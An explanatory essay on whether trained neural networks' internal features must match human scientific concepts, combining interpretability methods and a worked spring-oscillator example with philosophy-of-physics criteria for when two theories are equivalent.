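# Should a neural network's internal concepts match human scientific categories?

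## What interpretability compares, and why a match is expected

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers search for the internal quantities that the calculation depends on, in networks that predict text, sort images or forecast the motion of a physical system. They usually look for quantities that match concepts people already use, such as a grammatical category, a wheel or a velocity. Sometimes they find these, and sometimes they find a pattern that matches no textbook concept. There is disagreement about what such a mismatch shows. The network may have learned something wrong, it may represent the same facts in other terms, or the researchers' tools may have created the pattern. Philosophers of physics face a similar problem, because two formulations of one physical theory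 can share almost no basic quantities.

### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's prediction errors. Engineers do not choose what the units in the middle layers respond to. The units' outputs for a given input are called activations. The activations of a layer of 1,000 units can be pictured as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input, such as the speed of a ball or the subject of a sentence.

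A decomposition is any way of dividing activations, or a subject such as mechanics, into basic quantities or categories. A feature is a candidate unit of a representation, one thing that the network supposedly encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single units, directions in activation space and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task) as things called features, and attributes this loose usage to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Many researchers now prefer directions. A direction is a pattern of activity across units in fixed proportions, and the feature is strong when the activations contain a lot of that pattern.

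Single units lost favour because many respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats' heads and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these units polysemantic, a label that presupposes human categories. In the framework of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), the set of inputs that activate a unit is a concept, so a unit is mixed only relative to the human vocabulary. Definitions of a feature can presuppose human categories too. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow that a concept may have no natural human description, yet they introduce features as representations that correspond to human-interpretable concepts, so their definition assumes the match. It is safer to call any proposed unit a feature and leave open whether people have a name for it.

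A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations and fits the probe to predict the labels. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, citing evidence that networks encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. A probe is also limited to finding quantities that someone thought to label.

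Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information through interventions, in which they change some activations while the network runs and observe the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model completing a sentence about the capital of France. A researcher replaces some activations with those from the same sentence about Italy and checks whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, those activations carry information that differs between the two countries. The swap does not show which activations carry information the sentences share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

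A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that a researcher trains, without labels, on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary, one for each non-zero entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many entries at once. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature, and a person or a language model tries to name it from the inputs that activate it. The result can depend as much on the SAE and its training data as on the network being studied.

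### The argument that networks must share human concepts

Why should human quantities be in there at all? The expectation rests on an argument that researchers assume more often than they state. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, wrote it out in order to criticise it. It runs in four steps:

1. Networks now do things that only people could once do, such as classifying videos or writing fluent text.
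2. People rely on concepts when they do these things. They see a picture as made up of objects and treat a sentence as subject to grammatical rules.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. The concepts sit in identifiable parts of the network: its weights, units, filters, channels or layers.

*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz 2022) describes the version of this story told about image classifiers. The first layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine them into ears and fur, and the last layers combine those into a cat. If the argument were sound, Freiesleben notes, it would explain why networks work so well. It would also suggest that trying to predict naturally gives rise to human categories, including natural kinds, which supposedly reflect divisions in the world and not only human interests. Some researchers go further and expect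 all capable networks to converge on one set of categories.

Freiesleben defines a human concept broadly, as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The set of human concepts changes over time; "smartphone" was not one a hundred years ago. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value some function of the machine determines for every input. Its examples range from familiar ones, such as the machine refusing to answer, to unfamiliar ones, such as neuron 1383 firing. A concept can meet both definitions, since one concerns who uses it and the other what computes it. A concept that only a machine computes today becomes human once somebody learns to use it.

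Some of the four steps are much easier to check against evidence than others. Researchers can observe that networks perform well. Freiesleben accepts this for many settings but cautions that some networks succeed by shortcuts, like the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The claim that people rely on concepts belongs to psychology, and nothing inside a network can confirm it. The claim that networks must share these concepts is hard to test because of the word "must". Finding a human concept in one network shows only that this network developed it, and a single competent network without the concept would refute the claim.

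A network could do the tasks in other ways. To sort sweaters from shoes, it could use overall shape, which defines the classes, or pleats and laces, which people also notice. It could also use a typical sweater texture, which people ignore, or an accident of the photographs, such as the background. The evidence Freiesleben collects is mixed. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a network for a new task, which would fail if the network had learned only accidents. Kim and colleagues fitted directions to examples of chosen concepts and found that an image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines. But noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a panda a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks learn patterns that people do not use but that still predict the right class in ordinary images, so these altered inputs, known as adversarial examples,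 do not prove that the network has learned nonsense. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that more of the useful ones are non-human.

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give another reason to expect a network's concepts to differ from human ones. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate about the world, and training a network imposes no such demand. This seems right for an image classifier, but the argument is weaker for a language model because its training text is a record of human communication.

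The claim about identifiable parts is the easiest to test, provided we define what it means for a part to represent a concept. Freiesleben requires the part to become active on instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. The part must also have the concept's functional role, so that removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's effect on the prediction. By this standard, the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass, because a larger *m* gives a larger predicted pull.

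Single units do badly on both counts. Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people had labelled, and divided the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. They accepted a ratio of 4 percent as a match. Their best examples reached only 30 percent. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers later removed units from such networks, performance on the relevant class fell by about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That is a guess, since units that can compensate for each other's loss may matter a good deal when all of them are removed at once.

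None of this counts against directions, and the two requirements apply to them too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used the requirements as a working test for SAE features in Llama 3.1, an open language model. One feature activated on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. The feature roughly passes, though it did not activate on "ristretto" or "crema". Other features did not fit their labels, either in what activated them or in how they changed the output. Even when a feature fully meets the coactivation requirement, it can be unclear which concept it represents, because, as Räz observes, a region of an image that contains a plane also contains a tube with wings.

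### The opposite expectation

Sharkey and colleagues think that networks and people use different representations and perform different tasks. They therefore favor taking a network apart first and then asking what the parts do, instead of starting with a list of human concepts and looking for each one.

The evidence from Sharkey and colleagues varies in strength. A language model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 beats people at predicting the next piece of a text, and networks predict protein structures, which people cannot do at all. Success at a task beyond human ability seems a weak sign of different representations, since a network might apply more memory and speed to the same quantities that a biochemist would use. Sharkey and colleagues, however, regard it as an especially clear sign. Cases in which both people and networks succeed are stronger evidence. Image networks rely more than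 people do on texture, and may recognise an elephant by its hide where a person would go by its shape. Some identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them in photographs. A small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to add numbers that wrap around as on a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, which re-expresses the numbers as waves, whereas a person would carry digits.

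The fish and clock face examples both depart from human practice, but they should be judged differently. A network that relies on fingers to identify a fish will fail when the fish is in the sea. The wave method gives correct sums, and mathematicians knew about Fourier transforms long before any network used them.

### Confusion, alternative description and artifact

A mismatch is a difference between the decomposition that researchers find in a network and the standard human one for the same subject. It is a confusion if the network lacks or misrepresents distinctions that the subject requires over a stated range of cases. It is an alternative description if the network's quantities and the human ones can each be recovered from the other over a stated range. An artifact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that an instrument creates by interacting with what it measures, so getting the same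 result twice does not rule it out.

Räz distinguishes similar possibilities for internal patterns that fit no human concept: the network may fail to represent anything, or it may represent something people cannot grasp. Räz gives adversarial examples as a case of failure, but says they could also be useful patterns or artifacts. When an SAE has no feature for a concept a researcher wants, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that the network may divide the subject differently, the SAE's training data may have been too narrow, or its dictionary may be too small. These explanations could all be true of the same SAE.

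### Four ways to store one oscillator

A weight on a spring shows the differences exactly. Let the mass and the spring constant both equal 1, in suitable units, and let there be no friction. If *x* is the distance from the rest point and *v* is the velocity, the equations of motion are d*x*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = −*x*. If *x* = 3 and *v* = 4 at some moment, these two numbers determine all its later motion. After a time *t*, the position is 3 cos *t* + 4 sin *t* and the velocity is 4 cos *t* − 3 sin *t*. Four imaginary networks receive this state, and each stores it differently.

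| What the network stores | Values | Way back to position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | *x* = 3, *v* = 4 | None needed |
| Sum and difference | *s* = *x* + *v* = 7, *d* = *x* − *v* = −1 | *x* = (*s* + *d*)/2 = 3, *v* = (*s* − *d*)/2 = 4 |
| Amplitude and phase | *A* = √(*x*² + *v*²) = 5, *φ* ≈ −0.93 radians | *x* = *A* cos *φ* = 3, *v* = −*A* sin *φ* = 4 |
| Energy only | *E* = (*x*² + *v*²)/2 = 12.5 | None exists |

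Together, the sum and the difference also describe every state of the oscillator. A network that stores them can predict without converting back, because they obey their own equations, d*s*/d*t* = −*d* and d*d*/d*t* = *s*. Amplitude and phase make prediction even easier, because the amplitude stays at 5 while the phase grows by one radian per unit of time. This pair is slightly redundant, because adding a full turn to the phase leaves the state unchanged, and every phase describes the same state when the weight is at rest. This is a simple case of what physicists call gauge freedom, the freedom to change a description without changing what it describes.

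Energy is different because it can be calculated from the state, but the state cannot be recovered from it. The states (3, 4), (3, −4) and (5, 0) all have energy 12.5, yet a quarter of a cycle later the weight is at 4, −4 and 0 respectively. A network that keeps only the energy therefore lacks the information to predict the weight's position. It has enough to predict how far the weight will swing, since √(2*E*) gives 5 in all three cases. Both definitions therefore need a stated range.

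A quantity's familiarity is a poor guide to whether a network that stores it has kept what it needs. Energy is in every physics textbook, but the network that stores it has lost half of what it needs. The network that stores position plus velocity, along with the difference, has lost nothing, even though hardly any textbook treats that sum as a basic quantity. The sum is even a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, since a reader who has followed the table can use it and talk about it. Finding a mismatch with scientific categories is therefore a weaker result than finding a non-human concept.

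The same sum and difference can also be an artifact of which data were recorded. Suppose a researcher studies the network that stores position and velocity in two units on the same scale. The researcher uses principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, but records only the quarter of the cycle in which the weight moves outward on the positive side. Position then rises from 0 to 5 while velocity falls from 5 to 0, and the method returns the difference and the sum every time. With recordings of whole cycles, it would favour no direction. The method would give the same answer on the quarter-cycle recordings if the network had stored speed without its sign. The mismatch would still be an artifact, but the network would also fail to distinguish (3, 4) from (3, −4), and the recordings could not reveal this.

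Probes would not settle the matter either. A weighted sum can read *x* + *v* perfectly from the network that stores position and velocity, and *x* perfectly from the network that stores their sum and difference. Intervening on a single unit distinguishes the two networks. If the position is 3 and the velocity is 4, raising the stored position to 5 leaves the velocity at 4, while raising the stored sum from 7 to 9 changes the position to 4 and the velocity to 5.

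Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, found the same contrast in real networks. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the next position and velocity of frictionless oscillators, and considered three numerical methods the transformers might have learned. One combines several past states, one adds up the terms of a Taylor series, and one multiplies the current state by an exact matrix, the matrix exponential. Each method has its own coefficients. They found all three sets with probes, with best scores of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect reading. They then replaced the transformers' activations with ones rebuilt from one set of coefficients at a time. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than guesswork, against 11 for each of the other methods, and the errors were about ten times smaller.

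Kantamneni and colleagues also constructed artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. Probes still detected the other two methods in them, at close to the original strength, so the earlier readings for those methods were probably by-products of the matrix exponential. People invented the matrix exponential, so the result is a match of a kind, though the researchers had expected transformers to favour numerical methods over the sine and cosine formula that a physicist would write down. Their evidence was much weaker for oscillators with friction. All three candidate methods also came from the existing literature on numerical methods, and the experiments do not rule out that the transformer uses another method as well. Räz raises this worry about concept-finding methods in general, drawing on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best hypothesis in a limited set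 can still be false, because the set may not include the true one.

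## When two scientific theories are the same theory

Isaac Newton published the *Principia* in Latin in 1687, and the English translation of 1729 contains the same theory. It is harder to say whether the mechanics that Joseph-Louis Lagrange introduced in 1788 is also the same theory. Lagrange replaced Newton's forces with a single function related to energy, but the resulting motions agree with Newton's in ordinary cases. Philosophers of physics call two formulations theoretically equivalent if their claims about the world are the same, and have proposed several criteria for equivalence. For the oscillator, a line of algebra was enough to show that position and velocity carry the same information as their sum and difference. Theories also contain laws and claims about what exists, which are harder to convert from one formulation to another.

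Experts can mistake one theory for two. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg formulated quantum mechanics with matrices (arrays of numbers), and Erwin Schrödinger formulated it with waves. Barrett recounts in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics* that each found the other's version repulsive, and that John von Neumann showed in 1932 that the two are equivalent in at least one sense.

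### The same predictions

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they make the same predictions in every situation to which they apply. Newtonian gravitation and general relativity are not empirically equivalent, because they predict measurably different orbits for Mercury. Weatherall notes in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) that philosophers often treat empirical equivalence as necessary for theoretical equivalence. Some philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century, including Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon, thought it was also sufficient. One argument for this view comes from positivism, which holds that a statement has meaning only if measurement or mathematical proof can verify it. If positivism is right, empirically equivalent theories do not disagree about anything meaningful.

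Bohmian mechanics is a well-known reason to require more than matching predictions before calling two theories the same. In this version of quantum theory, particles always have exact positions, the laws are deterministic, and every measurement is ultimately a measurement of position. In the standard formulation, particles never have definite positions, and physicists can measure many different quantities. The two arguably predict the same results, but few people call them one theory, because they differ so much about the laws and the properties of objects. A strict positivist could reply that these differences are meaningless, so the example has force only for people who, like scientific realists, think that theories make claims beyond what we can observe.

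It can also be hard to establish that two theories make the same predictions. For Bohmian mechanics, physicists had to show that they could redescribe any measurement as a measurement of position, and they relied on assumptions about what instruments are possible. Sometimes a theory cannot describe a situation. It is unclear, for example, what Newtonian gravitation predicts near a black hole. In 2008 John Norton used this difficulty to argue that if we could match every situation in one theory with a situation in the other, the theories would be very closely related. They would probably be the same theory, or else one would be clearly preferable, perhaps because the other contained unnecessary structure.

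### Defining each vocabulary in the other

In the 1970s, Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed that two theories are equivalent if we can translate every claim of one into the other and back without changing which claims are true. Glymour made this precise with definitional equivalence, which logicians use to compare theories in first-order logic, the standard formal language built from predicates, "and", "not" and "for every object".

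A theory in first-order logic consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms. An explicit definition adds a new symbol *p* and a sentence of the form "for every *x*, *p*(*x*) if and only if *φ*(*x*)", where *φ* uses only the old vocabulary. A theory with such definitions added is a definitional extension of the original. It has more symbols but can't express anything new. Two theories *T*₁ and *T*₂ with no symbols in common are definitionally equivalent if adding definitions of *T*₂'s symbols to *T*₁, and definitions of *T*₁'s symbols to *T*₂, can produce two extended theories that prove exactly the same sentences.

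Orderings give a small example. The strict theory has the symbol < and two axioms: nothing is less than itself, and if *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*, then *x* < *z*. The non-strict theory has the symbol ≤ and three axioms: *x* ≤ *x* for every *x*; if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*, then *x* = *y*; and if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *z*, then *x* ≤ *z*. We add one definition to each:

- To the strict theory: *x* ≤ *y* if and only if *x* < *y* or *x* = *y*.
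- To the non-strict theory: *x* < *y* if and only if *x* ≤ *y* and *x* ≠ *y*.

Each extended theory now proves the axioms and the definition of the other. For instance, the extended strict theory proves that if *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ *x*, then *x* = *y*. If *x* and *y* were different, the definition would give *x* < *y* and *y* < *x*, and so *x* < *x*, which contradicts the strict theory's axioms.

Translating a claim into the other theory and back also preserves its meaning. "*x* < *y*" becomes "*x* ≤ *y* and *x* ≠ *y*", which becomes "(*x* < *y* or *x* = *y*) and *x* ≠ *y*". This is equivalent to the original claim, given the axiom that nothing is less than itself. Without that axiom, translation could lose information, since "*a* < *a*" would come back as a contradiction. So whether a translation works depends on both the definitions and the situations the theories allow.

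Definitional equivalence is too strict for some purposes. Mathematicians can build Euclidean geometry from points or from lines, but Barrett observes that the two versions are not definitionally equivalent. Definitional equivalence only allows explicit definitions of properties and relations of the objects a theory already has, and a theory of points has no lines among its objects. Morita equivalence is a looser relation that also allows definitions of new kinds of object, and under which the two versions are equivalent.

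The criterion is also hard to apply in physics, because physicists rarely state theories in first-order logic. *Found in Translation* (Meadows, 2025) gives the example of topology, the mathematics of continuity, which theories of spacetime depend on. One of topology's basic rules concerns combining any number of sets, even infinitely many, but functions in first-order logic take only finitely many inputs.

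Lawrence Sklar objected in 1982 that translation alone leaves out what a theory is about. The same mathematics can describe a pollen grain jostled by a fluid and the price of a share. If we replace "position" with "price", every sentence about the grain becomes a sentence about the share, and we can reverse the translation without loss. Yet a theory of pollen is not a theory of the stock market. De Haro (2019), in *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality*, makes a similar point with an equation that can describe either the spread of heat or the diffusion of particles. The usual reply is to require also that the theories be empirically equivalent and that the translation respect this equivalence, so that a claim about the grain's position cannot become a claim about money. This rules out the example, though Weatherall concedes that it is unclear how to state the requirement precisely.

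### Newtonian gravitation with and without a force

Glymour applied a looser version of the criterion to physics by comparing models instead of sentences. A model of a theory is one complete situation that the theory allows, such as a solar system with its masses, gravitational field and orbits. Glymour argued that if two theories are equivalent, each model of one determines exactly one model of the other, and translating that model back gives the original.

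The test case was two versions of Newtonian gravitation. In the standard version, spacetime is flat and masses produce a gravitational potential, which makes bodies accelerate. In the geometrized version, which Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed in the 1920s, there is no gravitational force. Mass curves spacetime, much as in general relativity, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths. Andrzej Trautman proved in 1965 that every standard model has exactly one geometrized counterpart with the same masses and trajectories. Conversely, every geometrized model that meets certain curvature conditions has more than one standard counterpart.

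The extra counterparts arise because the standard theory divides a body's motion into two parts: the motion it would have without gravity and the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a stone accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in a gravitational field of that strength. We can add 2 to the field everywhere, in the direction of the stone's acceleration, and choose a new standard of unaccelerated motion by which every body accelerates by 2 more in that direction. The stone now accelerates at 5 in a field of 5. It follows the same path relative to every other body, and Newton's laws still hold. The geometrized theory contains only the combination of the two parts, so both descriptions correspond to one geometrized model. Because the translation is many-to-one, Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent.

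Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, replies that the same argument would make the field and potential formulations of electromagnetism different theories, though physicists use them interchangeably. Physicists regard potentials that give the same fields as descriptions of the same situation. A good criterion should therefore require a translation to be unique only up to such differences. Glymour is right if we read the standard theory of Newtonian gravitation as treating the field of 3 and the field of 5 as physically different, but if we read them as two descriptions of one situation, the theories are equivalent, even though one has flat spacetime and the other curved.

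We have good reason to favour the reading that makes the theories equivalent. Weatherall notes that the standard theory leads to contradictions when physicists apply it to an infinite universe filled evenly with matter, unless they treat the different fields as descriptions of one situation. *Classical General Relativity* also lists resolving this problem among the benefits of the geometrized formulation. The theories are equivalent on either reading if all the matter lies in a bounded region and the gravitational field vanishes far away, because we then cannot add a uniform field.

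### Categories of models

To require uniqueness "up to physical equivalence", we need to say which models are equivalent. Weatherall does this with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, following a suggestion by Hans Halvorson. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When philosophers represent a theory as a category, the objects are the theory's models and the arrows are maps that preserve the models' structure. For example, a rotation that turns one solar system into another is an arrow. A functor is a translation from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves the result of following one arrow with another.

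Two categories are equivalent if some functor between them meets three conditions:

- It is essentially surjective: every object in the second category is the translation of an object in the first, or has the same structure as one. Nothing in the second theory lies beyond the reach of the translation.
- It is full: every arrow between two translated objects comes from an arrow between the originals. The second theory recognises no relations among the translated models that the first lacks.
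- It is faithful: different arrows between the same two objects stay different. A translation that sent a square to a bare point with a single arrow would fail, because it would merge the square's eight rotations and reflections into one.

The gravitational example shows how fullness can fail. The models with fields of 3 and 5 translate to the same geometrized model, which has an arrow to itself that changes nothing. If the standard theory has no corresponding arrow between the two original models, the functor is not full. When Weatherall adds arrows for changes of uniform field, the categories of the standard and geometrized theories become equivalent. By this criterion, two theories are categorically equivalent if their categories are equivalent and the translation also preserves empirical content.

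Barrett, in *four criteria for theoretical equivalence*, ranks the formal criteria from strictest to weakest: logical equivalence (the same models, in the same vocabulary), definitional equivalence, Morita equivalence and categorical equivalence. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) finds no plausible criterion between categorical equivalence and mere empirical equivalence. It also points out that building the categories takes considerable judgement. Meadows regards this as a weakness, because a different choice of arrows can make equivalent theories inequivalent, and the older method of translating sentences required no such choice. Weatherall sees it as an advantage, because the choice makes people state which differences between models they take to be real.

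### Whether a category can be matched too cheaply

Categorical equivalence compares how models relate to one another and ignores what is inside them. Hudetz (2018) argues in *Definable Categorical Equivalence* that this makes the criterion too easy to satisfy. An engineer can represent two forces on a bridge as vectors and add them to find the net force. The category of finite-dimensional vector spaces is equivalent to one whose objects are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with matrices as arrows. The number 3 stands in for every three-dimensional space, but it contains no vectors, so it cannot represent forces.

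The problem is worse when a theory has very few arrows. If the only arrows are those between models with exactly the same structure, and no model has symmetries of its own, then any two theories with the same number of distinct models count as equivalent. Weatherall describes an extreme case in which someone replaces each model of a physical theory with a structureless point and copies the original arrows. The resulting category hardly seems to be a physical theory. Hudetz proposes accepting only functors that reconstruct models, meaning that a single set of definitions must build every translated model from the internal structure of its original.

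Weatherall replies that a rich enough category already contains this internal structure in its arrows. The vector example supports him, because the arrows from the number 1 to the number 3 are columns of three numbers, which we can add just as the engineer adds forces. Dewar (2022) also argues in *On Internal Structure, Categorical Structure, and Representation* that the counterexample fails. But Weatherall's reply does not help when a category has too few arrows to reconstruct the internal structure from, so Hudetz's condition is still useful.

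Weatherall has also become more sceptical, arguing in *Why Not Categorical Equivalence?* (2018) that a category alone probably does not capture the structure of a theory. Sarita Rosenstock suggests using the three conditions more modestly, to find out what an already proposed translation loses. Other philosophers have strengthened the criterion. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) proposes that the theories should match both in the situations that obey their laws and in all the situations they can describe, lawful or not. Meadows extends Hudetz's approach by requiring that each theory's structures be definable from the other's in the full language of set theory.

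### Interpretation and duality

Kevin Coffey argued in 2014 that no formal criterion can determine whether two theories are equivalent. In his view, they are equivalent if they have the same interpretation, meaning they describe the same things, with the same structure and laws. This would explain why philosophers who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about gravitation, since they differ over whether the gravitational potential is real. It would also explain why Weatherall had to add arrows to the standard theory first.

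Hudetz agrees that interpretation matters but sees formal equivalence as groundwork, because once we have a translation, we can ask whether it preserves what the theories claim. *Symmetries as Isomorphisms* (2024) similarly treats categorical equivalence as necessary but not sufficient. Weatherall points out that the formal criteria have always included empirical content, and that Coffey's view only postpones the problem, because people can express the same interpretation in different ways and still need a way to tell when two interpretations are the same. That seems right, and it means the two sides disagree less than the debate suggests. Coffey is right that mathematics cannot identify what a theory is about, but a failed translation can still show that two interpretations differ.

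Physicists face this question with dualities, which are precise correspondences between theories that look very different. In string theory, T-duality relates a theory in which one dimension of space curls into a circle of radius *R* to a theory in which the radius is 1/*R*, in suitable units. Another duality relates a theory of gravity to a theory without gravity in one fewer dimension. Many physicists treat such pairs as descriptions of the same situation, and Dean Rickles argues that the apparent disagreements between them have no physical significance. Jeremy Butterfield argues instead that two T-dual theories are incompatible even though each translates perfectly into the other, because a circle of radius 2 is not a circle of radius 1/2.

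De Haro allows for both possibilities by using separate terms. A duality is a match of formal structure, while physical equivalence also requires the interpretations to be the same. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) also concludes that both must match. On this account, we can't tell from a duality alone whether Rickles or Butterfield is right about T-duality, because that depends on whether "radius" refers to the same thing in both theories.

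### Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics

Most textbooks treat the main formulations of mechanics as interchangeable. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) states as a theorem that Newton's, Lagrange's and Hamilton's equations are equivalent for particles whose forces come from a potential. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by its positions and velocities and a function called the Lagrangian. For the oscillator with mass and spring constant 1, the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, *L* = *v*²/2 − *x*²/2. The law of motion is that the rate of change of ∂*L*/∂*v* equals ∂*L*/∂*x*, which gives d*v*/d*t* = −*x*.

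Hamiltonian mechanics uses momentum instead of velocity. The momentum is *p* = ∂*L*/∂*v*, which here equals *v*, and the total energy is the Hamiltonian, *H* = *pv* − *L* = *p*²/2 + *x*²/2. Physicists call the conversion from *L* to *H* the Legendre transformation. The laws are d*x*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* = *p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*x* = −*x*, which give the same motion as before.

Jill North argued in 2009 that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are different theories because Hamiltonian mechanics needs less mathematical structure. She works out what structure a formulation requires and infers that, according to the theory, the world has that structure. Her *Formulations of Classical Mechanics* (2019) describes mathematical and metaphysical differences among the Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that may make them distinct theories. Barrett objects that taking the mathematics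 at face value counts too many formulations as different theories. Physicists write general relativity with either of two sign conventions, and the choice changes the mathematical structure of spacetime in the equations, so the two versions would be different theories by North's method.

Erik Curiel also rejects equivalence but prefers the Lagrangian formulation. In *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian* (2011), he considers all the ways a system can evolve as it interacts with its surroundings, and argues that this family has the structure of Lagrangian mechanics. If an outside force *f* pushes the oscillator's weight, for example, the equation for velocity becomes d*v*/d*t* = −*x* + *f*, but d*x*/d*t* = *v* stays the same, because no force can change the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position. This fact is built into Lagrangian mechanics, whereas in Hamiltonian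 mechanics the relation between velocity and momentum depends on the particular Hamiltonian.

Curiel gives position plus velocity as an example of a quantity without physical significance, because the equations of motion take their simple form in other quantities. One of the four imaginary networks stored this sum. For an undisturbed oscillator in these units, simplicity does not count against the sum, because *s* (position plus velocity) and *d* (position minus velocity) obey equations of the same form as position and velocity. Data from undisturbed oscillators therefore cannot show that one pair is more natural than the other. With an outside force *f*, the equations become d*d*/d*t* = *s* − *f* and d*s*/d*t* = −*d* + *f*. The force appears in both, but in only one of the equations for position and velocity.

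Barrett uses categorical equivalence to show that each side is partly right. If the arrows between Lagrangian models preserve the Lagrangian and those between Hamiltonian models preserve the Hamiltonian, the two theories are equivalent, as the textbooks say. But they are not equivalent if Hamiltonian mechanics includes every space on which its laws make sense, a result that supports North. One such space is the surface of a sphere, whose points can represent the directions of a spin of fixed size. The sphere does not divide into positions and momenta, so no Lagrangian model translates into it.

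The third comparison supports Curiel. Barrett now counts two models as equivalent whenever they have the same motions in their own state space, even if their Lagrangians or Hamiltonians differ. *Ambiguity appearing on the Hamiltonian formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (2016) gives an example that causes trouble for this criterion. For a weight that oscillates in two directions, *x* and *y*, with mass and frequency both 1, the usual Lagrangian is (*v*ₓ² + *v*ᵧ²)/2 − (*x*² + *y*²)/2, but *v*ₓ*v*ᵧ − *xy* gives the same motion. The two corresponding energy formulas agree in some states and differ in others. A weight at rest at *x* = 1, *y* = 1 has energy 1 by both, but a weight at *x* = 1, *y* = 0 that moves in the *y* direction with speed 1 has energy 1 by the usual formula and 0 by the other. The momenta differ too, because in the unusual version the momentum in the *x* direction is the velocity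 in the *y* direction. The translation therefore turns two equivalent Lagrangian models into Hamiltonian models that are not equivalent, since their motions in the space of positions and momenta differ.

Barrett concludes that whether the theories are equivalent depends on what we mean by "Lagrangian mechanics", "Hamiltonian mechanics" and "equivalent", and he thinks we should not expect a better answer. Adopting a criterion of equivalence also involves interpreting the theories, because the criterion implies that whatever differs between equivalent theories is not part of their content.

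These results cover only systems in which velocities and momenta determine each other completely. Barrett conjectured that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are inequivalent for other systems. Systems with gauge freedom are an important class of these, and Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, proves an equivalence for them after removing the redundant variables from both sides. *Quantum mechanics in configuration space in context* (2026) argues that a third formulation, Newton's, represents the properties of particles more directly than Lagrange's or Hamilton's. That could be true even if all three were one theory, since one formulation can describe the same facts more clearly than another.

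### What the criteria need from a network

A mechanics textbook gives a theory's states, laws and subject, but researchers studying a trained network have to decide which of its weights and activations correspond to the models of a theory. They could treat each pattern of activations in one layer as a model of one situation, such as an object at position 3 with velocity 4. Or they could treat the whole sequence of patterns from input to output as a model, in which case two networks that store the same quantities but calculate differently would have different models. They also have to choose the range of inputs, because a network's quantities might match the human ones over only part of it, just as the two theories of gravitation are equivalent on either reading for isolated matter but not for every distribution of matter.

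Researchers must next choose which translations to permit. If only weighted sums count, a network that stores amplitude and phase does not match one that stores position and velocity, although each pair determines the other. If any reversible rule counts, the standard is too loose. A network could give each of a million oscillator states an arbitrary serial number, and a lookup table could turn every number back into a position and a velocity. But the numbers have no internal structure that corresponds to either, much like Hudetz's number 3. His remedy suggests a middle course, requiring one compact rule that works for all states. Researchers also need to specify which differences do not matter. Otherwise phases of 0 and 2π count as different states, and amplitude and phase fail Glymour's test for the same reason that the gravitational potential did.

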